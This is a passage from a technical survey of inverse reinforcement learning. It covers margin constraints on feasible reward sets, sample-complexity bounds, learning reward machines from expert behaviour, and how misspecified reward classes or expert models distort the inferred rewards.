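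Metelli and colleagues (2023) use a looser definition, in which each gap is either exactly zero or at least β. This allows for an expert who used only one of two equally good actions. The example then requires D = 0 or D ≥ β. The set is no longer convex, because averaging a reward with D = 0 and one with D = β gives D = β/2. With 10 states and 4 actions, a deterministic expert rejects 30 actions. Each is either tied or worse by at least β, so the set can have up to 2³⁰ pieces, about a billion. The looser definition also keeps the zero reward, so it rules out small preferences but not the degenerate rewards that a margin is usually meant to exclude.

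The margin β means little unless something else fixes the scale of the reward. If rewards are unbounded, any reward that makes the expert's action strictly better meets any margin once we multiply it by a large enough number.

### How the set shrinks and then vanishes

At p = 0.6 with rewards in [−1, 1], D is at most 2.2. Only the reward that gives 1 for a1 and s+, and −1 for a2 and s−, reaches this limit. The table shows how much of the box of possible rewards remains under the strict definition, and how far the set moves if the learner estimates p as 0.59.

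| β | Share of the box that is feasible | Hausdorff distance to the estimated set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.02 |
| 2.1 | 0.003% | 0.11 |
| 2.18 | less than 0.00001% | 0.20 |
| 2.2 | a single reward | none, as the estimated set is empty |

A moderate margin does no harm here, but one close to the limit can. At p = 0.59 the largest possible D is 2.18, so any β above 2.18 leaves the estimated set empty, even though the estimate is off by only 0.01.

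The general pattern follows from the mixing argument used earlier for state-only rewards. Let M be the largest margin that any single reward in the class achieves for all rejected actions at once, and let η be the largest error in any gap. If the expert takes one action per state and the class is convex, mixing in the reward that achieves M gives

distance between the true and estimated sets ≤ 2η/(M − β), provided η ≤ M − β.

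The required margin β therefore uses up room that would otherwise absorb errors.

State-only rewards leave much less room for a margin. The largest gap they allow at p = 0.6 is 0.2, so with β = 0.2 an estimate of 0.59 again leaves no feasible rewards. Even with a smaller margin, this estimation error shifts the set. With β = 0.1, the condition is r(s+) − r(s−) ≥ 1 at p = 0.6 and ≥ 1.11 at p = 0.59, so the set moves by 0.11. Without a margin, the same error would not change the state-only set.

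A margin also doesn't remove the jump at p = 1/2. With β = 0.1, the state-only set is empty for every p between 0.45 and 0.55, and the sets on either side are further apart than they were without a margin. The distance between the sets at p = 0.6 and p = 0.4, for example, rises from 1 to 1.5. Without a margin, the distance could not exceed 1 because both sets contained the zero reward, which the margin excludes.

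Metelli and colleagues show the same effect in a longer task, where the agent collects the reward of s+ or s− at each of the remaining H − 1 steps. If p = 1/2 + ε, the largest gap is 2 + 2ε(H − 1). If β is set to this value but p is estimated as 1/2, the largest gap is 2, which is less than β, so the estimated set is empty. For ε = 0.1 and H = 2, β is 2.2, as in the table.

The example as printed needs some repairs:

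- The main text gives both actions in s0 a reward of zero, which produces a gap of only 2ε(H − 1). The derivation in the appendix uses 1 and −1, as the stated gap requires.
- The printed estimate is 1/2 − ε, but by symmetry a reward that favours s− then reaches the same gap, and the set is not empty. The appendix in fact calculates with 1/2.
- The set is empty only under the strict definition, because the looser one that Metelli and colleagues state always admits the zero reward.

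The long horizon they require, H ≥ 1 + 1/ε, is unnecessary, but their conclusion that a margin breaks Lipschitz continuity still holds. Under the looser definition, the reward with the largest gap is not in the estimated set, and the nearest reward in that set has D = 0 and lies at distance 1, however small ε is.

For a softmax expert, the action frequencies already fix every gap. All feasible rewards in the example therefore have the same D, so requiring a margin keeps either all of them or none. With λ = 1 and β = 1, it keeps them all if the expert takes a1 at least 73% of the time. There is little reason to require a margin, since the zero reward is feasible only for an expert who chooses evenly.

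### Margins that select one reward

Many IRL algorithms use a margin in another way, as a rule for choosing one reward from the feasible set. The set itself stays the same. Ng and Russell's linear programme, as Komanduru and Honorio restate it, maximises

(sum over states of the smallest gap) − λ × (sum of the absolute rewards),

subject to the feasibility inequalities and a bound on the rewards. Here λ is a penalty weight and has nothing to do with entropy. The penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states.

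In the two-outcome example with state-only rewards and p = 0.6, raising r(s+) by one unit adds 0.1 to the gap and λ to the penalty. The programme therefore returns 1 for s+, −1 for s− and 0 for s0 if λ is below 0.1, and the zero reward if λ is above 0.1. At p = 0.51 this threshold drops to 0.01. So even a rule that maximises the margin can return the degenerate zero reward when the available actions differ little in their effects.

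*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) chooses the weights of a linear reward w·f so that the teacher's path beats each alternative by at least that alternative's loss, a measure of how bad it is. For a robot planning a route, the loss could be the number of cells a path visits that the teacher did not, so only a path with few such cells can score almost as well as the teacher's. The method picks the shortest vector w that satisfies these constraints. In one experiment, it learned different cost maps for the same terrain from demonstrations of keeping to the road and of seeking cover, and the planner showed the matching behaviour in a region it had not seen in training.

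Maximum-margin planning also allows violations of the margin but penalises them, so the reward it picks can lie outside the feasible set. Suppose the teacher faces the two-outcome problem three times at p = 0.6 and takes a1 twice and a2 once. With one feature that is 1 in s+ and −1 in s−, only w = 0 makes all three choices optimal. Maximum-margin planning picks a positive w, under which the two choices of a1 are optimal and the choice of a2 is a mistake. This w is probably better for a robot, although it is not in the feasible set.

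A large natural gap makes this kind of learning easier. Ratliff and colleagues show that if the learner faces T planning problems in turn and sees the correct answer after each, its total loss grows at most in proportion to ‖w*‖√(T log T), where w* is a weight vector that meets every margin. In the example with a loss of 1 for the wrong action, the shortest such vector has length 5 at p = 0.6 and length 50 at p = 0.51.

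### One correct reward and the whole set

Komanduru and Honorio's β-strict separability resembles the strict definition, but it excludes no rewards because it requires only that at least one state-only reward meet the margin. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* points out that some β > 0 works whenever at least one reward makes the expert strictly optimal. The assumption therefore rules out only problems with unavoidable ties, though β may be tiny.

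The reward that achieves this β lies well inside the feasible set, so a small error in the transition probabilities does not push it out. A learner that needs only one correct reward can aim for the interior. Estimating the whole set also means locating its boundary, where the expert is only just optimal and even a small error can change whether a reward is feasible. Imposing a margin on every reward moves the boundary inwards, but the rewards on the new boundary are just as sensitive to error.

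Aiming for the interior also lets the learner check the result without knowing β. Komanduru and Honorio's algorithm keeps every estimated f(s, a)·R at 1 or more. If N is the sum of the absolute rewards it returns, and no entry of any f(s, a) is wrong by more than e, the true values of f(s, a)·R are at least 1 − eN. The reward is therefore feasible whenever e is at most 1/N. In the two-outcome example, an estimate of p = 0.59 gives N = 1/0.09, or about 11. The reward is then correct if the estimate is off by at most 0.09, which is its distance from 1/2.

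Experiments from 2019 compared the margin-based algorithm with Ng and Russell's programme on 30 random environments with 5 states and 5 actions, and 30 with 7 of each. With enough samples, the margin-based algorithm found a reward that was feasible in the true environment in almost every trial, while Ng and Russell's programme succeeded much less often. This is probably because the older programme maximises the sum of the gaps but lets individual gaps be zero, so its reward can lie on the boundary of the feasible set in some states.

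Their sample guarantee grows at least as fast as n³, where n is the number of states. The factor n² comes from treating α, the smallest probability of reaching any given state in one step, as a constant, but α is at most 1/n because the probabilities of reaching the n states sum to one.

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in the worst case a learner needs at least on the order of n log n observations, often written S log S. The result concerns state-only rewards, two actions, a known expert policy, a uniformly random starting state and a large n.

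In the simplest version of the construction, the expert's action a1 leads from every state to all n states with equal probability. Action a2 does nearly the same, but it reaches one special state with probability about 1.5/n and another state, which depends on the agent's current state, with probability only 0.5/n. The expert's action is then strictly better everywhere if and only if the special state has the lowest reward, so finding a reward that makes the expert strictly optimal means finding the special state. With n candidates, the learner needs about log n units of information, and Fano's inequality applies because each transition supplies only on the order of 1/n units.

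Metelli and colleagues describe the result as a bound on the number of trajectories, but the theorem bounds the length of a single trajectory. With 100 states, a learner who sees a trajectory of 47 states or fewer fails at least half the time. With 1,000 states, the corresponding length is about 800. The bound is modest, exceeding the number of states only when there are more than roughly 3,700.

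The margin in this result also shrinks as n grows. Komanduru and Honorio set β at about n^(−3/2)/√2, or 0.0007 for 100 states. For smaller β, their bound is of order log n/(n²β²). Like the upper bound, it grows as 1/β², but with α = 1/n the two still differ by a factor of about n⁵.

Experiments compared the bound with the performance of five IRL algorithms on problems with 7 states, 7 actions and β of about 0.0032. For these problems, the lower-bound formula gives about 370 observations, while the guarantee from 2019 requires about 1.4 billion at 95% confidence, even with the most favourable α. With a number of observations near or below the lower bound, all five algorithms succeeded in fewer than half the trials, and they improved only well above it. The bound predicts this result, but a much higher bound would too, and the proof covers problems with two actions rather than seven.

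## Rewards driven by a finite-state machine

Someone who has to fetch a key and then open a door has no use for the door until they hold the key. If the state records only the person's position, no reward r(s, a) can express this. A reward that switches at a fixed time doesn't help either, because the time needed to find the key varies between attempts.

The reward could instead depend on the whole history of states and actions, but then far more rewards fit the expert's policy. Suppose there are 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, and any state can follow any other. If rewards can vary with the time step, a softmax expert's policy leaves 50 numbers free, one per state and step. If they can vary with the history, it leaves about 26 million free, one per history. Every policy that gives all actions positive probability also fits some history-dependent reward, so the class rules out none of these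 policies. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that rewards for single transitions cannot express some tasks. But they doubt that general history-dependent rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of histories grows so quickly with their length.

### Reward machines

A reward machine keeps only a limited summary of the history. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2020) defines it as a finite automaton, which has finitely many internal states, here called nodes. Each state of the environment has a label, such as "key", "door" or "other". When the agent enters a state, the machine emits a reward and moves to its next node. The reward and the next node depend only on the current node and the label of the state entered.

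The key-and-door task needs two nodes, "no key" and "has key", and the door gives a reward only in the second. The environment's state and the machine's node together form the state of a larger, ordinary MDP. The expert knows the current node, but an observer usually doesn't.

In a more general version, each node emits a reward function r(s, a, s′) instead of one number per label. A single node can then represent any reward that depends only on the current transition. But as Toro Icarte and colleagues point out, no reward machine can count how many times the agent has reached a state, because it would need a new node for every count. The machines below emit one number per label unless stated otherwise.

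Limiting the number of nodes restricts the class. With N nodes and m labels, there are N^(Nm) possible transition functions, each with Nm reward values. For 4 nodes and 4 labels, that is about 4.3 billion transition functions, each with 16 values. Raising the limit never removes a reward, since duplicating a node leaves the reward unchanged. The class isn't convex, because the average of two rewards may require a machine that tracks the current node of each original machine, which can take up to N² nodes.

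### Two machines with the same behaviour

Consider two rooms, labelled K for key and D for door. At each step, a softmax expert with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 chooses which room to be in next. Every demonstration starts in K, and the machine also reads the label of the starting room. Two machines could be behind the expert's choices:

- Machine A has one node. It pays 1 for D and 0 for K.
- Machine B has two nodes. In the first, both labels pay 0, and reading K moves the machine to the second node for good. The second node pays 1 for D and 0 for K.

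Since the first label is always K, machine B is in its second node before the expert makes any choice. The expert therefore chooses D 73% of the time under both machines, and no number of demonstrations from K can distinguish the two machines.

A demonstration that starts in D can distinguish machine A from machine B. The expert's first move is to K 27% of the time under machine A and 70% of the time under machine B, because under B the door gives a reward only after a visit to K.

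Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, give a general method for finding such observations. Their automata model environments, not rewards, but the idea carries over. The algorithm runs two candidate automata side by side and searches for a reachable pair of nodes whose predictions differ. It returns either a shortest separating history or a certificate that data collected in the current way will never separate the two. Its results matched a brute-force check on all 3,700 pairs they tested.

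### From behaviour to logical constraints

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, infer the machine from a softmax expert's behaviour alone. The observer sees states, labels and actions, but not rewards or nodes. They describe the expert by a prefix tree policy π(a | s, σ), which gives the action probabilities in state s after the label history σ. They call two machines policy-equivalent if they produce the same prefix tree policy in the given environment. Behaviour can identify a machine only up to this equivalence, so it cannot distinguish machine A from machine B when every demonstration starts in K.

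The method first infers the machine's transitions. If the expert acts differently in the same state after two label histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair a negative example. The converse doesn't hold, because an expert can behave identically in two different nodes.

For every pair of nodes i and j and every label, a true-or-false variable records whether the label takes the machine from i to j. A satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of logical conditions, then looks for a machine in which

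- each node has exactly one successor for each label, and
- the two histories in every negative example end in different nodes.

When the time spent on a subtask doesn't matter, an optional third condition requires that a label leading into a node also keeps the machine there. The search starts with one node and adds another whenever the solver finds no solution. Once the transitions are fixed, the reward is linear in known features, one for each combination of node and label. Solving the linear system from the 2024 paper on identifiability then gives the reward values.

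Histories can be arbitrarily long, but those of length at most |S|u² are enough to test a candidate machine, where |S| is the number of states and u is an upper bound on the number of nodes. When the true machine and the candidate run together, the environment's state and the two machines' current nodes form one of at most |S|u² combinations. A longer history must therefore repeat a combination, and removing the steps between the repeats changes neither the final state nor the final nodes. So if a long negative example contradicts the candidate, a short one does too.

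From this, Shehab and colleagues conclude that their algorithm always returns a machine policy-equivalent to the true one. However, the solver never checks whether any rewards explain the policy. Suppose the expert in the two rooms earns 1 for changing rooms and 0 for staying. A two-node machine that records the last room produces this reward. But the expert's behaviour in each room doesn't depend on earlier labels, so there are no negative examples and the search stops at one node. A one-node machine can reward only the room itself, and no such reward explains an expert who leaves each room 73% of the time.

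The conclusion does hold if nodes may emit any function of state and action, which the paper also allows. In that case, the reward λ log π(a | s, u), where u now denotes the node, always fits. If nodes instead emit one number per label, the search would have to continue until the second step also succeeds.

### Experiments with known and estimated policies

The first tests used exact policies. In the patrol task, an agent visits four rooms in a fixed order. The stacking tasks involve three blocks and three piles, and one adds a configuration the agent should avoid.

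| Task | States | Nodes allowed | Sufficient depth by the theorem | Depth used | Machines found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patrol | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | 6 |
| Patrol with hallway | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | 6 |
| Stacking | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | 2 |
| Stacking with avoidance | 60 | 4 | 960 | 8 | over 1,000 |

In the first three rows, every machine found is the true one with its nodes renamed, so these tasks needed far less than the theorem's depth. The hallway makes the patrol task harder because the agent must pass through it between rooms, so reaching a given node takes a longer history.

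In the last task, a machine with three nodes reproduces the behaviour of the true one, which has four. Two of the true nodes are final. One gives a reward of 1 at every step after success, and the other gives no reward after the agent has passed through the bad configuration. The agent can't influence its reward in either node and acts at random in both. A smaller machine can therefore merge them and give the whole reward for success immediately. With a discount factor of 0.99, a single reward of about 100 replaces the unending rewards of 1.

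With a finite number of demonstrations, two histories count as a negative example only if the difference in observed behaviour is unlikely to be due to chance. In the two-room example, suppose some demonstrations start in room D and machine B is the true one. For 95% confidence, the test needs about 47 visits to D after a history with the key and about 47 after a history without it. If the behaviours differed by only one percentage point, it would need about 88,000 after each.

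In the stacking task, 24 machines were consistent with 1,000 demonstrations, 4 with 5,000, and only the true machine and the same machine with its nodes renamed with a million. In the avoidance task, 4 three-node machines remained after 1,000 demonstrations and after a million. The remaining ambiguity is about what happens after the bad configuration, when the agent moves at random and rarely produces the history that would resolve it.

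False negative examples are a bigger problem, because a single one can make the conditions contradictory. In an experiment with a simulated robot arm that had to reach three targets in order, between 1.4% and 1.9% of the negative examples were false, even with a million trajectories, and the ordinary solver found no machine. Shehab and colleagues then used a solver that satisfies as many of the negative examples as possible. This left two machines, counting those that differ only in the names of their states as the same.

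They also applied the method to 200 recorded trajectories of thirsty mice in a maze with 127 locations. When allowed two nodes, it found a unique machine, in which the mouse first seeks water and then explores or returns home. This matches what other researchers had reported, but the reward values fit poorly. The distance between the predicted and observed policies was 2.66, compared with 2.97 for a random policy. The data therefore support the change of goal after drinking much better than they support the particular reward values.

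Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, drop the assumption that the observer knows the labels. The same depth is still sufficient, but listing every history up to that depth is impractical. Their algorithm samples from the machines that still fit the data and looks for a pair of histories that lead to the same node in about half of the sample and to different nodes in the rest. If the expert behaves differently after the two histories, the query rules out the machines in which they lead to the same node. Otherwise it rules out nothing, since different nodes can produce the same behaviour.

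In the patrol task, histories of length 6 left 1,152 solutions, of which 36 were the true machine with its nodes and labels renamed. With 250 queries for each additional step of depth, the algorithm had narrowed the solutions to those 36 by depth 13 in 29 of 30 trials. Random queries still left 378 solutions on average.

### Which machine and which reward values

The feasible set has a discrete part, the possible transition functions, and a continuous part, the reward values that fit each one. For a softmax expert, the reward values that fit a given transition function form an affine set, which may be empty. For an optimal expert, they form a cone that contains the zero reward, so behaviour alone never rules out a transition function.

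In the softmax case, potential shaping gives each non-empty piece a dimension of at least N, where N is the number of nodes in the machine. Each node u can be assigned any number Φ(u), and adding γΦ(next node) − Φ(u) to the reward emitted in u leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged. The new reward still depends only on the node and the label. A machine with more than one node therefore never has rewards that are identifiable up to a constant in a single environment with discounting and no final step.

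Machine A has two reward values and the policy gives one log-odds, so only the constant remains free. Machine B has four reward values. If the expert starts in both rooms, the policy gives two log-odds, which leaves two numbers free. One is the constant, and the other raises the first node's reward for K by 1 and its reward for D by 0.1. So even an observer who knows which machine is right can't tell from behaviour whether the expert values the key itself or only the access it gives.

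The search for the machine's transitions doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities, so errors in those probabilities affect only the reward values. Errors in the expert's policy can add or remove whole pieces of the feasible set.

*A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (Zhou and Li, 2022) has an engineer design the machine and leave some reward values blank, so the machine's discrete structure doesn't have to be inferred. The engineer can also constrain the values, such as by requiring two of them to sum to at most zero. These machines may include counters, which ordinary reward machines lack. In a key-and-door game, agents trained with an ordinary machine and hand-picked values made no progress in 5 million steps. Agents trained using a machine with counters and values inferred from demonstrations did best.

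### Ranking machines by probability

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, look for one probable machine instead of describing the whole set. They assume a Boltzmann-rational expert and take the number of nodes and the list of possible reward values as known, so the rewards are discrete, like the machine's structure. Each machine's posterior is proportional to its prior times the probability of the demonstrations under that machine. The prior favours rewards of zero and labels that leave the machine in the same node, and they exclude the machine that always gives zero reward.

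There are too many machines to check them all, so Topper and colleagues use simulated annealing. The search starts from a random machine and repeatedly changes some of its transitions and rewards at random. It always accepts a better machine and sometimes accepts a worse one, though less often as the search goes on. Their final score raises the posterior to a power between 1/300 and 1/50 and then multiplies it by the prior again. This gives the prior more weight than it has under Bayes' rule, so the highest-scoring machine isn't necessarily the most probable one.

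They tested the method on three grid worlds, kept the best of three runs on each, and trained a new agent on the inferred reward. The table shows the average true reward per episode.

| Task | Nodes | Demonstrations | Expert | New agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recharge, drying off first if wet | 3 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deliver coffee without breaking decorations | 3 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
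| Same, with weak coffee worth 1 and strong coffee worth 2 | 4 | 300 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The agent can outperform the expert because the expert's choices are noisy, while the agent fully optimises the inferred reward. These scores show that the inferred machines lead to good behaviour in the same grid, but a wrong machine from the feasible set could score just as well there.

When two machines predict the same behaviour, the odds between them stay at their prior value for any sample size. Murjani and Patel prove the corresponding result for models of environments. Adding a duplicate node to machine A in the two-room example gives both machines two nodes. If the possible rewards are 0 and 1, the prior of Topper and colleagues then favours machine B by three to one, because B has one more zero among its rewards. If every demonstration starts in K, the odds are still three to one after a million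 demonstrations.

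## When the true reward lies outside the assumed class

If the true reward lies outside the assumed class, the feasible set may be empty, in which case the observer knows that something is wrong. But the set may instead contain rewards that are all wrong yet fit the expert's behaviour perfectly, and then the observer cannot tell from the set that the class is wrong.

The two-outcome example shows the second case. Suppose a softmax expert with λ = 1 faces it at p = 0.6 and likes taking a1 regardless of the outcome. The true reward is 0.2 for a1 and 0 for everything else, so D is 0.2 and the expert takes a1 about 55% of the time. An observer who assumes a state-only reward solves 0.1 (r(s+) − r(s−)) = 0.2 and concludes that s+ is worth 2 more than s−. This reward fits the observed frequencies exactly, so further demonstrations at p = 0.6 only make the observer more confident in it.

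Now let a2's chance of reaching s+ change, while a1's stays at 0.6.

| Chance that a2 reaches s+ | Predicted frequency of a1 | Actual frequency of a1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (as observed) | 55% | 55% |
| 0.51 | 54.5% | 55% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 55% |

In the last row, the inferred reward ranks the two actions in the opposite order from the true reward, so an agent that maximises the inferred reward always takes a2 and loses 0.2 every time.

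The two rewards differ only by potential shaping in the original environment, so the unrestricted feasible set contains both. Restricting the class to state-only rewards removes the true reward but keeps the wrong one. All the remaining rewards have the same gap between the outcomes and lead to the same predictions, so agreement within a feasible set is not evidence that the class contains the true reward.

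The bound on rewards could have exposed the error if the expert had liked a1 a little more. A reward of 0.3 for a1 would require a gap of 3 between the outcomes, but rewards in [−1, 1] can differ by at most 2. If the expert is optimal, the error is even harder to detect, because constant rewards always fit the expert's behavior.

### Testing a class

A class of rewards fits a softmax expert if the corresponding linear system has a solution. This condition can rule out a class only if the system has more equations than independent unknowns. The two-outcome example has one equation and one unknown gap, so without the bound the class fits every frequency.

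A third action makes the test informative. Let a3 reach s+ with probability 0.9 and, like a2, carry no reward of its own. The expert now takes a1, a2 and a3 about 38%, 31% and 31% of the time. Comparing a1 with a2 gives a gap of 2 between the outcomes, as before. But the expert takes a2 and a3 equally often even though a3 is far more likely to reach s+, which requires a gap of 0. No state-only reward satisfies both, so the feasible set is empty.

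When the frequencies are estimated, even a correct class rarely fits exactly, so the observer has to compare the misfit with the expected sampling error. If the class is correct and the misfit is weighted by the inverse of its sampling covariance, its squared size approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per spare equation. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 21 spare equations if the kernel condition holds, so the squared weighted misfit should be around 21 and exceed 32.7 in 5% of samples. In the three-action example, which has one spare equation, a test at the 5% level needs about 900 observed choices to reject the state-only class 80% of the time.

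These figures assume known transition probabilities. Errors in those probabilities add to the misfit and can make a correct class fail. A larger tolerance, like the one Shehab and colleagues derive from Hoeffding's inequality for rewards that switch, rarely rejects a correct class but accepts more wrong ones.

A rejection also doesn't show which assumption failed. Suppose the data in the three-action example come equally from two softmax experts, both with state-only rewards. One values s+ at 2 more than s−, and the other values it at 2 less. Their pooled frequencies imply a gap of −0.46 from comparing a1 with a2, but 0.12 from comparing a3 with a2. Because these estimates differ, the state-only class fails the test, even though it is right for both experts. The false assumption is that a single expert produced the data.

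When the system has no solution, the least-squares fit that Cao and colleagues suggest works well if the misfit is only noise. But if the class is wrong, the result depends on how one measures the misfit. For the single expert who likes a1, treating the three actions symmetrically gives a gap of −0.15 between the outcomes, while measuring a1 and a3 against a2 gives 0.12, which reverses the ranking of the outcomes.

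Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour formulate IRL as a search for the reward that minimises the expert's suboptimality, measured with the entropy bonus or other penalty included. Their method therefore still returns a reward when the class contains no feasible one. In the three-action example, minimising suboptimality is the same as maximum likelihood and gives a gap of −0.16. The resulting reward is the best state-only description of the expert's choices in this environment, but there's little reason to trust it in another.

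The observer needs a different environment to detect a wrong class that fits perfectly, however much data the original environment provides. In the original two-action example, the observer could infer the reward at p = 0.6, change a2's chance of reaching s+ to 0.9, and compare the predicted 35% with the expert's choices. About 50 choices are enough to reject the prediction 80% of the time.

### Wrong models of the expert

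An observer can also have the right reward class but the wrong model of how the expert chooses. Skalse and Abate study which errors of this kind are harmless when the reward is unrestricted and the expert's policy is known exactly. The stricter of their two criteria requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, and the looser one requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

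| Assumed expert | Harmless errors for the ranking of policies | Harmless errors for the optimal policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Wrong temperature | Any expert who takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often |
| Softmax | Wrong λ | No simple description |

The first row assumes an expert that takes all optimal actions equally often, so its policy shows exactly which actions are optimal. Another expert's behaviour would lead to correct conclusions only if it took the same set of actions as this expert for every possible reward, which would make it the same expert.

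The Boltzmann-rational and softmax models use the same exponential formula, but confusing them can lead to wrong inferences about the reward. Suppose one action leads to a room with a single option worth 0.5, and another leads to a room with two options worth 0 each. With λ = 1, a softmax expert values the second room at log 2, or about 0.69, because choosing between the options adds entropy, so it picks that room 55% of the time. An observer who assumes the expert is Boltzmann-rational will conclude that the second room has the better rewards.

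Errors in the discount factor are a more common worry. Skalse and Abate prove that if a model cannot distinguish rewards that differ by shaping, no error in the discount factor is harmless, however small, unless the agent's actions never affect the next state. With a wrong discount factor, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true reward on their distance scale from 0 to 1. The same holds for wrong transition probabilities. Both results apply to all three standard models of the expert.

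The reason is that shaping cancels only at the discount factor used to compute it. In the two-outcome example with p = 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.9, shaping the reward with Φ(s+) = c and Φ(s−) = −c leaves D unchanged. If the discount factor is really 0.89, D shifts by 0.002c. For c = 1,000 the shift is 2, which is enough to reverse almost any preference. With rewards in [−1, 1], c can't be nearly so large, and changing the discount factor by 0.01 changes D by at most 0.002 for any given reward. As with changes in the environment, the theorem is alarming mainly because it allows rewards of any size.

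A state-only class also helps, because it usually excludes the shaped rewards that cause the trouble. For the softmax expert who leaves the first of two rooms 70% of the time and the second 30%, the inferred difference between the rooms' rewards is 0.85 divided by the discount factor. The difference is 0.94 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 1.06 with 0.8, so a moderate error in the discount factor has a moderate effect on the inferred rewards. However, the test of the class can't detect this error, because λ and the discount factor only rescale the unknowns in the linear system for state-only rewards and don't affect whether a solution exists.

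Skalse and Abate examine more generally what happens if both the true and the inferred reward must belong to a smaller class. Errors that are harmless when all rewards are allowed remain harmless under this restriction. The restriction can make further errors harmless only if the original model was too ambiguous for the purpose even without error. For example, an optimal expert's policy usually doesn't determine the ranking of policies, but it could if the class were small enough. These results assume that the true reward is in the class, so they don't apply when it isn't.

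Even with the right model of the expert, a small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking of the actions. With λ = 1, an expert with D = 0.01 takes a1 50.25% of the time, and one with D = −0.01 takes it 49.75% of the time, although their rewards rank the actions in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous model of the expert has this problem, but note that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero. They suggest requiring rewards to have a minimum size or normalising them.

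But the measure of size has to exclude whatever the behaviour can't reveal. A reward of 1 everywhere plus a tiny preference for a1 or a2 is large in total, but the preference is just as hard to infer from behaviour as it would be without the constant. Setting a minimum for |D| would work. If |D| is known to be at least 0.5, the expert takes a1 either more than 62% or less than 38% of the time, and a modest sample is enough to tell which.

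Real people don't follow any of the three models. They tend to discount the future hyperbolically rather than exponentially and to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models led to smaller errors. They also cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that learning the reward and the expert's model together doesn't solve the problem, because degenerate combinations always remain available even if the learner prefers the simplest combination.

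### When a fit carries over to a new environment

Even if the true reward is in the class, the feasible set can be too large to predict behaviour reliably in other settings. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, for experts with an entropy or similar penalty, all feasible rewards lead to the same behaviour under every transition law near the original and every level of the safety constraints if and only if the feasible set contains only the true reward and its shifts by a constant.

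The proof finds two transition laws, arbitrarily close to the original, under which every other difference between rewards can be detected, including shaping. However, the theorem concerns exact agreement. In the table at the start of this section, moving a2's chance of reaching s+ from 0.5 to 0.51 separates two shaped rewards by only half a percentage point. A reward known only up to shaping already fails the theorem's exact standard after this small change, but it does serious damage only when the environment changes more.

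A restricted class can satisfy the condition. For rewards that are linear in known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a test based on the ranks of two matrices, one containing the features and the other containing the shaping directions and safety costs. If the rank of the two matrices placed side by side equals the sum of their separate ranks, no nonzero combination of features is also a combination of shaping directions and safety costs, so only one reward in the class fits.

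The test uses the environment and the features but assumes that the true reward is a combination of those features. In the two-outcome example, a single feature with value 1 in s+ and −1 in s− passes the test. An observer of the expert who likes a1 would therefore identify a single, incorrect reward.

Their experiment used a 36-cell grid in which moves succeed 90% of the time. The true reward was 0.5 in two cells and 0 elsewhere, and two safety rules limited how often the expert could enter certain cells. The smaller reward class had one feature for each of the 20 boundary cells and passed the rank test. The larger class had one for every cell and failed the test. All learners received the expert's exact visit frequencies, but some learners ignored the safety rules. The table shows how much value, including entropy, the resulting policies lost under the true reward.

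| Reward class | Learner knows the safety rules | Loss with the rules in force | Loss after removing the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary cells | Yes | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| All cells | Yes | Practically 0 | 0.0017 |
| Boundary cells | No | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| All cells | No | 0.010 | 0.59 |

In the second row, the class includes the safety costs, since each is 1 in the restricted cells and 0 elsewhere. Raising the reward in those cells doesn't change the behaviour of an expert already constrained by a rule, but it does change the expert's behaviour once the rule is removed.

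The last two rows show that judging the classes only by how well they fit in training would lead one to choose the worse of the two. A learner who ignores the safety rules has to explain the expert's avoidance of some cells through the reward. The larger class can do this better, so its loss in the original setting was a tenth of the smaller class's. But the explanation was false, and after the rules were removed, the larger class's loss was twice the smaller class's.

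Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also varied the number of demonstrations from 10 to 10,000. The policy error fell towards zero for the learner that was given the rules and stayed large for the one that wasn't. Because more data can't correct a wrong assumption, their finite-sample guarantee requires the class to contain a feasible reward. With 20 features between −1 and 1, weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, and a discount factor of 0.9, about 21,000 trajectories of 42 steps are enough to bring the average loss per step below 0.1 with 95% confidence.

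### Scoring rewards by compatibility

The feasible set treats a reward that almost explains the expert in the same way as one that contradicts everything the expert does. Lazzati and colleagues proposed a graded alternative in 2024, called reward compatibility. The score of a reward r is

C(r) = best achievable total under r − the expert's total under r.

A score of zero means the expert is optimal under that reward, and the feasible set contains exactly the rewards with this score. Higher scores mean a worse fit, so C measures incompatibility.

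Lazzati and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup, and chooses the muffin. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup is infeasible, but its score is only 0.01. If the muffin's value is 0 instead, the reward is still infeasible, and its score is 1. The first reward is clearly the better model of this person. But swapping its values for the cake and the soup leaves the score at 0.01, because choosing the muffin doesn't show which of the other two the person prefers.

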